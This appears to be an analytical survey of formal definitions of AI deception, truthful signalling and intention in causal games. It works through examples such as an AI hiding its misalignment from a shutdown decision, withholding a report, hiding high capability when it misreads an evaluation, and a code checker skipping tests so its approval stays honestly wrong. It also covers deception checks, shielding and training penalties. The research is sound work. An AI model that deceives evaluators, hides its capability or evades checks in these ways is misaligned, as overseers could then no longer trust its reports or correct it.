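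The second condition excludes some ordinary deception. Suppose a dealer lies about the condition of a car and also offers a discount. A buyer who knew the car's true condition might buy it at the lower price but not at full price, so the dealer could influence the decision even in the second model. Under the definition, the dealer then has no incentive to signal, and therefore none to deceive, even if the lie contributed greatly to the sale. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two kinds of influence without modelling beliefs.

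### Truthful signalling

The definition of truthful signalling applies to any policy, whether or not it is part of an equilibrium. In a game between two agents, S's policy truthfully signals Y if, for every best response by T,

T's decision = T's decision under some best response in the model with the link from Y, with probability 1

S's policy stays the same in both models. An AI that reveals its type passes, because the human shuts it down exactly when it is unaligned, with or without the link. An AI that always helps fails, because the human's decision always depends on the AI's type with the link but cannot depend on it without the link.

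Friedl and colleagues judge answers, so to compare their verdicts with these, we treat helping as the answer "I am aligned". An AI that always helps then gives a false answer half the time and knows it, so its policy is neither truthful nor honest. A policy of revealing its type is both truthful and honest. The two approaches give the same verdicts on these policies, but only under the answer-based one does an aligned AI count as truthful just because it says it is aligned. Truthful signalling can't be used to judge a single answer, because the listener's response also depends on what the speaker would have done if it were unaligned.

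#### Deception and truthfulness between two agents

Ward and colleagues prove that if S has an incentive to signal Y at an equilibrium of a two-agent game, then S has an incentive to deceive T about Y exactly when its policy does not truthfully signal Y.

In one direction, a truthful policy rules out an incentive to deceive. Such an incentive requires that T's decision at the equilibrium match no best response in the model with the link, but if the policy is truthful, the decision matches at least one.

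The other direction takes four steps:

1. Suppose S has an incentive to signal Y but not to deceive. Then some best response with the link leads to the same decisions that T makes at the equilibrium.
2. T therefore earns as much without observing Y as it could by observing it.
3. All of T's best responses without the link earn this same amount. Each is still available with the link, since T can ignore Y, so each is a best response there too.
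4. Whichever best response T chooses, it therefore acts as it might if it observed Y. S's policy is truthful.

The result fails with three agents. Suppose a speaker tells the truth to a clerk, who does not care whether the message reaches the listener. At one equilibrium, the clerk passes the message on, the listener acts on it, and the speaker has no incentive to deceive. But discarding the message would also be a best response for the clerk. So the speaker's policy is not truthful, because the definition requires the truth to reach the listener under every best response by the others.

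#### When truth is best for the listener

In the shutdown game, the human averages 1, the most the human can get, if the AI reveals its type. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if S affects T's reward only through T's decision, T can do no better than when S truthfully signals Y.

The proof relies on the value of information. With S's policy fixed, T can always ignore an extra observation, so observing Y never lowers the reward of T's best response. A truthful policy gives T the same reward as observing Y would.

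As written, the theorem's condition is probabilistic and requires that S's decision provide no more information about T's reward once we know T's decision. The shutdown game can violate this. If the AI reveals its type and the human leaves every AI on, the human earns 1 from those that help and −1 from those that don't, so the AI's action predicts the reward without causing it. The condition has to be causal, meaning that every path of arrows from S's decision to T's reward must go through T's decision. Ward and colleagues check the example this way, by looking for paths that bypass T's decision.

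The theorem also requires Y to be everything that T could usefully learn from S. Suppose the human earns up to 1 for correctly judging the AI's type and up to 5 for correctly judging whether a reactor is overheating. An AI that reveals only its type signals that type truthfully, but the human would earn more with an AI that revealed only the state of the reactor.

Holding S's policy fixed also matters. In a forum post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that extra information can lower an agent's expected reward when others adapt to it. For example, an adversary who knows that you have learned something may behave more cautiously. The theorem compares what T earns under different policies of S. It does not imply that a new source of information would help T if S changed its policy in response.

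### A deceived human with accurate beliefs

At the equilibrium of the shutdown game, the human correctly believes that half of the AIs that help are unaligned. The human therefore has no false belief about the AI, even though the AI has an incentive to deceive.

The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises this problem with an imaginary predator that copies the mating flashes of its prey. Once the prey adapt, a flash no longer makes them think that a mate is more likely than a predator. The post asks whether the flash still deceives them. The reasoning of Ward and colleagues implies that it can, because an animal that saw which creature was flashing would behave differently.

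Their definition therefore covers keeping a listener ignorant as well as misleading it. Some other definitions that focus on the listener are narrower. For example, the definition in the survey *AI Deception* (2025) also doesn't depend on intentions, but it requires the listener to form a false belief and act in a way that benefits the AI.

### The vault and its unreadable coordinates

Ward et al.'s second game simplifies the diamond vault example from Christiano et al. The diamond is in the vault with probability 0.5, and only the AI can see whether it is there. The AI can say "diamond", say "no diamond", or give a prediction in coordinates so precise that the human cannot understand them. It earns 1 for the coordinates and 0 for either plain statement. The human earns 1 for guessing correctly whether the diamond is there.

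At every equilibrium, the AI gives the coordinates and the human guesses correctly half the time. Plain, true statements would let the human guess correctly every time, so the AI has an incentive to influence the guess. If the human could see the diamond, nothing the AI said would matter, so the AI also has an incentive to signal. The human sometimes guesses wrong without seeing the diamond but would always guess correctly if they could see it, so the AI has an incentive to deceive.

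The definition of this "incentive to influence" only requires that some policy worse for the AI would change the human's guess. It is not a motive in the usual sense, because the AI's reward does not depend on that guess. Ward and colleagues describe the deception as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions. The *AI Deception* survey would not count it as deception, because the AI does not benefit. Neither would *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023), because its definition requires intention.

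The answer-based verdict depends on the question. If someone asks for the diamond's exact position, the coordinates are both truthful and honest. If someone asks whether the diamond is in the vault, the coordinates are neither truthful nor honest, because they are not a possible answer.

Whether the AI signals truthfully depends on what the listener can understand. Ward and colleagues represent a human who cannot read coordinates by making "coordinates" a single value in the diagram, which the AI chooses regardless of where the diamond is. For an engineer who can read them, the modeller would include a separate value for each position. The engineer could then work out whether the diamond was in the vault, so the same coordinates would signal the truth.

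### The report that the AI withholds unread

In the third game, an AI and a human are part of a nuclear command system. An intelligence report predicts an attack with probability p. The AI cannot read the report but decides whether the human can. The human earns 1 for launching a strike when the report predicts an attack or for holding back when it does not, and −1 otherwise. The AI earns 1 if the human does not launch and −1 if the human does. The values of p in this table are additions to the example.

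| p | AI's choice | Human's best response | AI earns | Human earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | reveal | launch if the report predicts an attack | −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | withhold | always launch | −1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| 0.2 | reveal | launch if the report predicts an attack | −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.2 | withhold | never launch | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

When p is 0.7, the AI prefers to reveal the report, because the human would otherwise launch every time. The AI's signal counts as truthful because the human acts on the report. When p is 0.2, the AI prefers to withhold the report, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it has an incentive to deceive the human about something it does not know. Their definition of deception is not a moral judgment, since many people would approve of an AI that prevented a nuclear launch by withholding a report.

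#### Plans for situations that never arise

When p is below 0.5, there is an exception to Ward and colleagues' claim that the AI has an incentive to deceive at every equilibrium. It arises when the AI withholds the report and the human would not launch even after reading that an attack was coming. This plan does not lower the human's payoff while the AI withholds the report, so it can be part of a best response. The AI then earns 1 whatever it does, so all its policies are best responses. An incentive to influence requires at least one policy that is not a best response, so the AI has no incentive to influence, signal or deceive, although it still keeps the human uninformed.

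A similar exception exists when p is 0.7. If the human plans to launch whatever the report says, the AI may as well withhold it. Ward and colleagues intend to use stricter kinds of equilibrium in future work. One of these, subgame perfect equilibrium, would exclude both plans because it requires sensible choices even in situations that never arise. Truthful signalling avoids the problem because the AI's policy is tested directly against all the human's best responses to it. Withholding the report fails this test for either value of p.

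A game can also have several equilibria that differ in how much the speaker reveals. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes a deterrence game with eight equilibria. In one, the defender sends an explicit warning when its capabilities are strong and a vague one otherwise, so the attacker can infer whether the defender is strong. To determine whether a system has an incentive to deceive, we need to know both the game it is in and the equilibrium it has reached.

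#### Honesty about an unread report

The answer-based criterion applies only if somebody asks the AI a question. If p is 0.2 and the human asks what is in the report, the AI's best guess is "no attack". That answer is honest, though wrong one time in five. But the human learns nothing new from it, so an AI that gives this answer and withholds the report still fails to signal the truth.

Ward and colleagues note that basing deception on honesty instead of truthfulness would exclude this case, because the AI does not observe what it conceals. Like Evans and colleagues, they warn that a system could manipulate its own beliefs to deceive people while remaining honest. For instance, a code checker whose goal is to approve a program could avoid running the test that might reveal a fault. If most programs work, its best guess is still that the program is correct, and it can honestly say so. But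 if the program has a fault, the checker does not signal the truth, because developers who knew about the fault would not release the program.

### A speaker who always says the opposite

Some policies that consist entirely of lies also count as truthful signalling. Ward and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definition. Suppose the AI in the vault says "no diamond" whenever the diamond is there and "diamond" whenever it is gone. A human who knows this policy does best by guessing the opposite, and is always right. The human would make the same guesses if they could see whether the diamond was there, so the AI truthfully signals its location. Under the answer-based criterion, all the AI's answers are untruthful and dishonest.

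The same is true of any code that uses a different message for each value of the variable. A listener who knows the code can work out the value from the message, so observing the value would add no information. Every best response without the link therefore remains a best response with it, as truthful signalling requires.

Likewise, when there are two possible answers, a speaker who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time. The listener can reverse the first speaker's answers but will still be wrong one time in ten with either speaker, so both speakers fail the test by the same margin.

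The economics paper *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying by the accepted meanings of messages and deception by how the audience interprets them. By these definitions, the reversed answers are lies that do not deceive a human who knows the code.

A human who takes the reversed answers literally is wrong every time and earns 0. This human doesn't affect whether the policy counts as truthful signalling, because taking the answers literally is not a best response. If people don't know whether the AI speaks plainly or in reverse, the modeller can add a chance variable for this. If both are equally likely, the AI's answers carry no information, and its policy does not count as truthful signalling.

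### Measuring what a trusting listener believes

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, also judge a speaker by its effect on a listener, but they assume that the listener is trusting. One language model plays, for example, a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house, and another plays the buyer. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the average increase in the buyer's error per statement by the seller:

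(error after the conversation − error before it) / number of statements by the seller

The error is the sum of the differences between the buyer's beliefs and the truth. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and the buyer initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it is spacious and a 0.5 probability that it has a garage. The buyer's error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the seller says only that the house is spacious, a buyer who trusts 90% of statements raises the probability that it is spacious to 0.9. The error rises to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, and belief misalignment is 0.4.

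A seller who always said the opposite of the truth would score very badly here, although that policy would satisfy truthful signalling. A seller who said nothing about the garage would leave the buyer's belief about it unchanged, so the silence would add nothing to the score. That silence fails truthful signalling if knowing about the garage would change the buyer's decision.

To compare measures, 20 people rated how deceptive the speaker was in a total of 60 conversations across four tasks. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, and the share of false statements at 0.609. This suggests that people judge deception partly by its effect on the listener. But a measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed, whether towards the truth or away from it, correlated at 0.738. With only 60 conversations, the difference between 0.738 and 0.788 is weak evidence that belief misalignment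 is the better measure of the two.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task with a penalty for belief misalignment. The trained model scored 0.11 on belief misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, but its task reward was also lower (0.40 versus 0.53). Like the weather reporter's reward, the penalty works only for facts that developers can check.

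## The war game: belief and deception read from behaviour

To calculate belief misalignment, we need to know how probable the listener finds each statement. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, instead infer an agent's beliefs from what it does and what it would have done if it had observed something else. Their program checks whether a policy is deceptive, using the definitions of belief, intention and deception that Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt had proposed.

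The main example is a war game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its strength and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak, plus 2 if the opponent does not attack. The opponent earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

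Under the honest policy, the signaller takes the action that suits its type, and the opponent's best response is to attack whenever the signaller retreats. The table compares the honest policy with always defending, against the same opponent.

| Signaller's policy | Type | What happens | Signaller earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | strong | defends, no attack | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
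| honest | weak | retreats, opponent attacks | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| always defend | strong | defends, no attack | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| always defend | weak | defends, no attack | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 |

The honest policy earns the signaller 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average, and always defending earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. Always defending lowers the opponent's average from 1 to 0.9. The opponent still does best to spare a signaller that defends, since attacking would earn only 0.1, so always defending and the opponent's policy form a Nash equilibrium.

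### Structural causal games

Sahbane and colleagues represent the war game as a structural causal game, a multi-agent diagram in which each chance or utility variable is a fixed function of the variables that point into it and its own random input. A setting assigns a value to every random input. The war game has two settings, one in which the signaller is strong and one in which it is weak. The setting and both policies together determine the value of every variable.

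We can take a single play of the game, change one decision and work out what would have happened instead. For example, if a weak signaller defended and the opponent held back, we can say that the opponent would have attacked if the signaller had retreated. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) developed these games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* by combining Koller and Milch's diagrams with Pearl's methods for working out what would have happened.

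### Belief

An agent believes a proposition φ if it meets two conditions:

1. It acts as though it had observed that φ is true.
2. It would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

Let φ be "the signaller is strong", and suppose a weak signaller defends. The opponent holds back, as it would have done after seeing that the signaller was strong. If it had seen that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. The opponent therefore falsely believes φ.

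The opponent correctly assigns probability 0.9 to a defending signaller being strong. The human in the shutdown game also had correct probabilities, but the behavioural definition attributes a false belief to that human too, because the human leaves an unaligned AI on, just as they would an aligned one.

The second condition needs care because the opponent never observes the signaller's strength. Hammond and colleagues distinguish between changes made after the agents have fixed their policies and changes the agents learn about in time to adapt. In their example, somebody forces a worker to go to university. A firm's hiring system that lacks this information will treat the degree as usual, while one that has it may change its policy. The belief test needs the version in which agents adapt. An opponent that had to keep to "attack if the signaller retreats" would ignore any new information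 about strength, so it would have no beliefs about strength.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate this definition and use the word "acceptance" for acting as though φ were certain. They note that an agent cannot believe both φ and its opposite, and that it never has a false belief about something it observes directly.

### Intention and deception

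An agent intends to cause an outcome if that outcome is reason enough to choose its policy over some alternative. To test this, we suppose the outcome is guaranteed and ask whether the agent would then do at least as well with the alternative. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn the signaller 1 + 2 = 3 whatever its type, compared with 2.9 for always defending. The signaller would then switch to the honest policy, so it intends to prevent an attack by defending.

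S deceives T about φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. It intends the opponent to hold back, and the opponent falsely believes that it is strong. The signaller does not believe this, because it defends whatever its type and so does not respond to φ. (Sahbane and colleagues say in their walk-through that it does not believe it is *weak*. That is also true, for the same reason, but the definition requires that it not believe it is strong.) A strong signaller that defends does not deceive the opponent, because the opponent's belief is true.

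### The deception check, line by line

The check takes a game, the agents' policies, a reference policy for S and a proposition φ. It then runs as follows:

1. Choose a setting that it has not yet tried.
2. Run the game in that setting with the given policies.
3. Work out whether S intends to cause T's decision, compared with the reference policy.
4. Work out whether S believes φ and whether T does.
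5. Work out whether φ is true.
6. Mark the setting as deceptive if S intends T's decision, T believes φ, S does not believe φ, and φ is false.
7. If the setting is deceptive, stop and report deception.
8. Otherwise, return to line 1.
9. If no settings remain, report that there is no deception.

For a signaller that always defends, the strong setting passes at line 6 because φ is true. The weak setting meets all four conditions, so the check reports deception. The honest policy passes in both settings because the opponent attacks weak signallers and so does not believe they are strong.

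These verdicts depend on using the honest policy as the reference at line 3. Suppose we use "always retreat" instead. If the opponent were certain not to attack, always retreating would earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1, which is still less than 2.9, so the signaller would not switch. Guaranteeing the opponent's decision therefore reveals no intention, and the check passes a policy it should reject.

Sahbane and colleagues ask for a reference policy that is known to be safe. "Always retreat" is safe in their sense because the opponent responds by attacking every time, which is the opposite of what the signaller wants, so the signaller deceives nobody. The reference policy also has to match what the signaller would do if it had no reason to mislead, and somebody has to know that it does before running the check.

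### Two ways to prevent deception

The experiment compared three ways of training the signaller. The first had no safeguard. The second used path-specific objectives, which remove S's influence on T's decision during training. The third used shielding, in which a monitor replaces unsafe policies with a safe one.

We remove the path of influence in the war game by deleting the arrow from the signaller's decision to the opponent's. The opponent's behaviour during training then no longer depends on what the signaller does, so the signaller's only reason to prefer one action is the 1 point it gets for choosing the action that suits its type. The signaller learns the honest policy and still follows it in the real game.

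Shielding starts with a safe reference policy. The program finds the policy that earns the most and runs the deception check on it. If the policy passes, it becomes the new reference. Otherwise, the signaller keeps the old one.

In the second game, T bets on a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. S sees the number and sends a report. S usually does best if T bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more if T bet on the next number up, counting 0 as the next after 2. Sahbane and colleagues do not give the amounts, so suppose S earns 1 for a correct bet and, in those cases, 2 for a bet on the next number up. If S always reports honestly, it earns an average of 1. If it misreports only in those cases, it earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and T still does best to follow the reports because they are right 90% of the time.

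| Training | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| no safeguard | deceptive, highest reward | deceptive, highest reward |
| path of influence removed | not deceptive, best honest reward | not deceptive, lower reward |
| shielding | not deceptive, best honest reward | not deceptive, best honest reward |

Removing the path fails in the number game because S can earn a reward only by influencing T. Without that influence, all reports are equally good in training, so S learns nothing. If it ends up always reporting 0, T bets correctly one time in three, and S earns 0.4 with the amounts above. Sahbane and colleagues point out that this method prevents an agent from teaching or coordinating with people as well as from deceiving them.

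The success of path removal in the war game also depends on the two types preferring different actions, because removing the incentive to mislead does not guarantee that the agent will inform anyone. Suppose that weak signallers also earned their extra point by defending. A signaller trained without influence would then always defend. It would pass the deception check, since it would defend even if the opponent were certain not to attack, but the opponent would know no more than before and would still earn 0.9.

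Sahbane and colleagues call their games simplistic, because anyone can find the best policies by hand. Each game lasts for one step, and T's policy is fixed. They also say it is unknown whether shielding reliably finds good safe policies. If the starting reference is already the honest policy, the shield only has to reject the deceptive one, so success in these games is weak evidence that shielding would work elsewhere.

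The check tries every setting. This is easy in the war game, which has two settings, and the number game, which has six, but it might be impossible in realistic problems. Sahbane and colleagues suggest sampling settings at random, though the check could then miss rare deception. If S deceives T in one setting out of a thousand, and all settings are equally likely, 1,000 independent samples will miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

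### A signaller with no belief about itself

Under the behavioural definition, a signaller that always defends has no belief about whether it is strong or weak, even though it observes its own strength, because it acts the same way whatever it sees. In the terms of Friedl and colleagues, by contrast, a weak signaller assigns probability 1 to being weak. If we treat defending as the answer "I am strong", a weak signaller that defends is answering dishonestly.

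Starace and colleagues are more cautious. They call a belief that does not affect behaviour "unidentifiable" from behaviour, which leaves open whether the agent holds it.

The definition of deception still gives the expected result because its third condition only requires that S not believe φ. Philosophers have proposed this weaker condition for other reasons. James Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case in which Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, Michael has deceived her under Thomas Carson's definition. Unlike Michael, the signaller knows exactly what it is hiding.

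We can infer what the signaller knows by looking at more of its behaviour. To test for intention, we supposed that the opponent would never attack, and found that the signaller would switch to defending when strong and retreating when weak. To do this, it must distinguish between its types. The intention test therefore relies on information that is not used in the belief test. An observer who compared the signaller's policies under many interventions, as Richens and Everitt do, could conclude that a weak signaller knows it is weak.

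The problem does not arise in the number game, because S's report depends on the number even when S lies. S reports a 1 when it sees a 0, but would have reported a 2 if it had seen a 1. By the behavioural test, S believes that the number is 0 and T believes that it is 1. Under this definition, a liar has beliefs if its lies vary with the facts, but may not if it tells the same lie every time.

If the signaller cannot see its own strength, it still always defends, and the opponent is wrong just as often. But this signaller would defend even if the opponent were certain not to attack, because it is probably strong, and defending would earn 2.9 compared with 2.1 for retreating. It therefore does not intend to influence the opponent, and so does not deceive it. The signaller that knows its strength differs from this one in intention, not belief, since neither has a belief under the definition.

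### Acting on an unlikely possibility

Behavioural belief also depends on the payoffs. Suppose attacking a weak signaller earns the opponent 20 instead of 1, and the signaller still always defends. The opponent expects 0.1 × 20 = 2 from attacking and 0.9 from holding back, so it attacks. This is what it would have done if it had seen that the signaller was weak, and it would have held back if it had seen that the signaller was strong. By the behavioural test, it believes the signaller is weak, even though it gives this a probability of only 0.1.

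The opponent's best guess is still "strong", and it would honestly say so if asked. Similarly, people buy insurance against fires they do not expect. The behavioural test identifies the possibility an agent acts on, which is the most probable one only if mistakes in either direction are about equally bad. They are in the original war game, so the opponent's behavioural belief there matches its best guess.

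### Dishonesty without deception, and deception without dishonesty

A lie doesn't deceive an opponent who doesn't believe it. Suppose only 40% of signallers are strong, and all signallers defend, strong and weak alike. The opponent expects a payoff of 0.6 from attacking and 0.4 from holding back, so it attacks. A weak signaller that defends has given a dishonest answer, but the opponent acts as though the signaller is weak, which is true. When the signaller is strong, the opponent's belief is false, but the signaller has not deceived it, because the signaller did not want the attack.

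An honest answer can also deceive. In an old joke retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel says "To Pinsk". Trofim knows this is true, but calls Pavel a liar because he thinks Pavel wants him to believe the destination is Minsk. If Trofim had been less clever and concluded that Pavel was going to Minsk, the double bluff would have deceived him. Pavel would have intentionally caused a false belief that he did not share, even though his answer was truthful and honest.

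A developer who wants to prevent both problems needs both tests, because the best-guess criterion does not detect double bluffs and the deception check does not detect lies that fail.

### Should deception require intention?

The dictionary definition of "deceive" that Mahon quotes is to "cause to believe what is false". This definition covers a white object that looks red in a certain light. It also covers Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, while Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers say Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him, because deception requires intention. Others accept that people can deceive by accident. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's definition covers unintentional deception and also includes letting somebody remain ignorant.

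Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives an argument for requiring intention in a definition of machine deception. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade without admitting it. Those cases would count as deceptive under a definition based only on outcomes, although the program never chooses an answer for its effect on anyone. The intention test excludes the program, because the coins would land the same way even if its user were certain to stay ignorant.

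Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false report. A trader that has used inside information can protect its gains by denying it, while one that has not would gain nothing by falsely confessing. If a system prefers only the profitable falsehood, this is evidence that the benefit of misleading people explains its choice. It does not show that the system devised the strategy, since a person may have supplied it.

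The case against requiring intention for deception is that the listener may be just as badly off when the signaller doesn't intend to deceive. The opponent in the war game loses 0.1 on average whether or not the signaller can see its own strength. A regulator who wants to limit harm might therefore prefer a definition without intention, like the one in the survey *AI Deception*. But a developer who wants to know whether a system will look for new ways to mislead people needs to know why it chose its policy.

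Sahbane and colleagues' definition requires S to intend T's decision, but not T's false belief. Suppose a dealer offers a discount to persuade a customer to buy a car. Because of something a friend said, the customer wrongly believes that the car has a new engine, and would not buy it without that belief. The dealer knows that the engine is old but has said nothing about it. All three conditions hold, so under this definition the dealer has deceived the customer without causing the false belief. Chisholm and Feehan would agree, since they count allowing somebody to keep a false belief as deception. Under the traditional definition that Mahon sets out, the deceiver must intentionally cause the false belief, so the dealer has not deceived the customer.

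### Later work on intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) made the definition of intention more precise. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were sure to receive it anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, even though he knows it will happen, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

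An agent may act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, but she would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. The definition allows a set of outcomes to provide the reason, as long as no smaller set would be enough. It also specifies the settings in which the agent intends each outcome. In the war game, a weak signaller intends to prevent an attack, but a strong one does not, because the honest policy would have prevented the attack anyway.

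An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best that could happen under the agent's policy. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues give the counterexample of a video recommender that earns its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender cannot make anybody fall asleep, but under the earlier definition, the only way it intends people to keep watching is by falling asleep. Under their own definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence, and the graph must contain a path of arrows from the agent's decision through the intended outcome to its reward. In the war game, that path runs through the opponent's decision, and training with path-specific objectives removes it.

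*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead treats intention as a matter of degree. It calculates an "intention quotient" for what an agent did and measures how much control the agent had. If the quotient falls in an inconclusive middle range, or the agent had too little control, the method gathers more evidence from similar imagined scenarios.

#### Reading intentions from behaviour

The definition by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues depends on the agent's own model of the world. They illustrate this with a philosophers' example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill anyone by running over the pedestrian, because in his model the pedestrian and his uncle were two different people.

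Observers usually cannot see an agent's model, so the same work also defines intention in terms of behaviour. An agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. This definition agrees with the model-based one if the agent is optimal under every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only for a strictly higher reward.

The behavioural version worked well for agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent, trained only on levels with the coin at the far end, kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so collecting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect the coin.

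A test with GPT-4 was harder to interpret. The model translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, because it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle, in which case it did not intend to teach the user. Or it may have understood all along, and the extra sentence made it prioritise avoiding harm more and being helpful less, in which case it may have intended to teach them. The two replies alone cannot settle which explanation is right, because they do not show what the model believed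 about the situation.

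## The misread evaluation: an agent that is wrong about the game it is playing

An agent may know the answer to a question and still misjudge why somebody is asking. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives an example in which a human is testing whether an AI reports its own capability truthfully, but the AI thinks it is being tested for dangerous capability. A MAID is a multi-agent influence diagram, the kind of graph used for the shutdown game.

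The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI observes its capability and reports "high" or "low", and the human decides whether to deploy it. The AI earns 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The rest of the game depends on which test the human is running.

| | Honesty test (real) | Capability test (imagined by the AI) |
|---|---|---|
| The human sees | capability and report | report only |
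| The human earns for deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| The human earns for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| The human deploys if | the report is true | the report is "low" |

Foxabbott and colleagues do not calculate what the AI earns on average, so these figures are an addition to the example.

| AI's policy | Average in the imagined game | Average in the real game |
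|---|---|---|
| always report "low" | 1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| report truthfully | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 1 |

The AI therefore always reports "low", although truthful reporting would earn it more. The human deploys it when its capability is low, which is nine times out of ten, and doesn't deploy it when its capability is high. Foxabbott and colleagues write that the AI hides its high capability and the human never deploys it, which is right only when its capability is high.

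### A reason to lie that exists only in the AI's model

We check whether a policy is truthful in the objective model, where always reporting "low" gives a false answer with probability 0.1. But whether the AI has a reason to follow the policy depends on its subjective model.

The policy is also dishonest. The AI observes its capability in both models, so when its capability is high, its best guess is "high" with probability 1, but it says "low". The referee who suspected a bribe made false calls honestly, because his mistake changed what he believed about offside. The AI is mistaken about the human, which changes its reasons for answering but not its best guess.

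Rewarding true answers makes honesty the best policy only if the agent knows what the reward is for. Here, a larger reward for truth in the real game would not change the AI's behavior, because the AI does not think it is playing that game. Suppose instead that the AI assigns probability q to being in the honesty test. The two policies differ only when its capability is high, since both report "low" otherwise. Saying "high" then earns q − (1 − q) on average, and saying "low" earns (1 − q) − q, so telling the truth earns more if q is above one half.

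Under the listener-based definitions of Ward and colleagues, the AI cannot have an incentive to deceive the human about its capability in the real game, because the human already sees it. Even "always report low" counts as truthful signalling there. In the imagined game, the AI does have an incentive to deceive, and the same policy does not count as truthful signalling. A developer who looked for such incentives only in the real game would find none, even though the AI would lie.

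### Beliefs about beliefs

An ordinary multi-agent diagram cannot represent this situation because it applies only when all the agents know which game they are playing. Foxabbott and colleagues introduce incomplete-information diagrams, which consist of a set of agents, a set of models (the evaluation needs only two) and one of those models designated as objective. Each model contains a diagram of the game and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the set of models.

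| Model | Human's belief | AI's belief |
|---|---|---|
| honesty test (objective) | certain of the honesty test | certain of the capability test |
| capability test | certain of the capability test | certain of the capability test |

These two rows determine all of the agents' higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about one another's beliefs. For example, to find what the human thinks the AI thinks the human believes, we start in the first row. The human's belief there points back to the first row, the AI's belief points to the second row, and the human's belief in the second row is the capability test. We can repeat these steps to any depth. The only restriction is that agents know their own beliefs, so an agent assigns zero probability to any model in which its beliefs would be different.

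In a footnote, Foxabbott and colleagues add that the objective model can also be read as the beliefs of whoever draws the diagram. On that reading, a policy is truthful if, as far as the modeller knows, it never errs.

Friedl and colleagues suggest using these diagrams to make their account of evaluators more realistic. In the code checker example, they assumed the engineer had a correct model and could go wrong only by missing evidence. An engineer with a separate subjective model could see everything the agent sees and still make predictable mistakes, for instance by thinking a certain kind of fault is rarer than it is.

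#### No common prior

Game theorists usually assume that agents' beliefs come from a common prior. Following John Harsanyi, they imagine that chance selects a model with probabilities everybody knows, and that each agent then updates on its private information. Let p(S) be the prior probability of model S, and let P_i(S′ | S) be the probability that agent i gives to model S′ when S is the true one. A common prior must satisfy

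p(S′) = the sum over all models S of P_i(S′ | S) × p(S)

for every agent i and every model S′. In both rows of the table, the AI gives the honesty test probability zero, so p(honesty test) = 0. A common prior would therefore rule out the very situation the agents are in, and Foxabbott and colleagues do without one.

The difficulty comes from the AI's certainty rather than its ignorance. A prior of q would satisfy the equation if the AI gave the honesty test probability q in both models and the human always knew which test it was.

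### Why Nash equilibrium does not suit this game

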